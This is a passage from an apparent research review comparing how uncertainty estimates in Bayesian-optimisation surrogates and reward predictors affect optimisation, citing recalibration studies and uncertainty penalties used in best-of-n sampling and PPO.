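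Li, Rudner and Wilson also tested the predictions and the uncertainty estimates separately. They built hybrid surrogates that combined the mean of one method with the uncertainty of another, and ran the search with each. Networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and infinitely wide networks often had better means, while standard Gaussian processes had better uncertainty estimates. A method can therefore find better optima even when its uncertainty estimates are worse. Reward predictors could be combined in the same way, for example by subtracting a Laplace uncertainty from an ensemble's mean score. This would show whether the mean or the uncertainty is responsible for a better policy.

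### Cases in which better uncertainty helped

*Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (2023) reports that recalibration improved Bayesian optimisation. Its method recalibrates a Gaussian process as new points arrive, which suits data that change because of the search itself. On standard test functions, the recalibrated search found lower minima than the original and could reach good values in fewer steps. These results average only five runs from a fixed starting set, so they are weaker evidence than Foldager and colleagues' thousand runs per surrogate. The two studies also used different recalibration methods. Foldager and colleagues discuss a similar positive result from 2021 by Shachi Deshpande and Volodymyr Kuleshov, and suspect that the small samples explain it.

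The clearest evidence that uncertainty estimates for reward predictors can improve the policy comes from comparisons that keep the predicted rewards the same and change only the treatment of uncertainty. Yang and colleagues found gains in best-of-n from deducting a Laplace uncertainty estimate, and Coste and colleagues found gains in PPO from a variance penalty. A different mean or higher accuracy can't explain these gains. They show that some uncertainty estimate is better than none, but not that a better-calibrated one would have helped more.

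Felicioni and colleagues come closer to comparing good uncertainty estimates with bad ones. Their comment moderator did better with a full last-layer covariance than with a diagonal one or untuned dropout.

In all these cases, the uncertainty differed between the options in a single decision and could change which one the system chose, which a constant correction to all rewards cannot do. The decisions also involved options outside what the labels covered, either because optimisation was strong, as in Yang and colleagues' best-of-n with thousands of samples, or because there were still few labels. In addition, no other control had already removed most of the errors.

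Using the same uncertainty estimates differently can also improve a policy. Lindner and colleagues, for example, used them to choose clips that helped distinguish between candidate policies.
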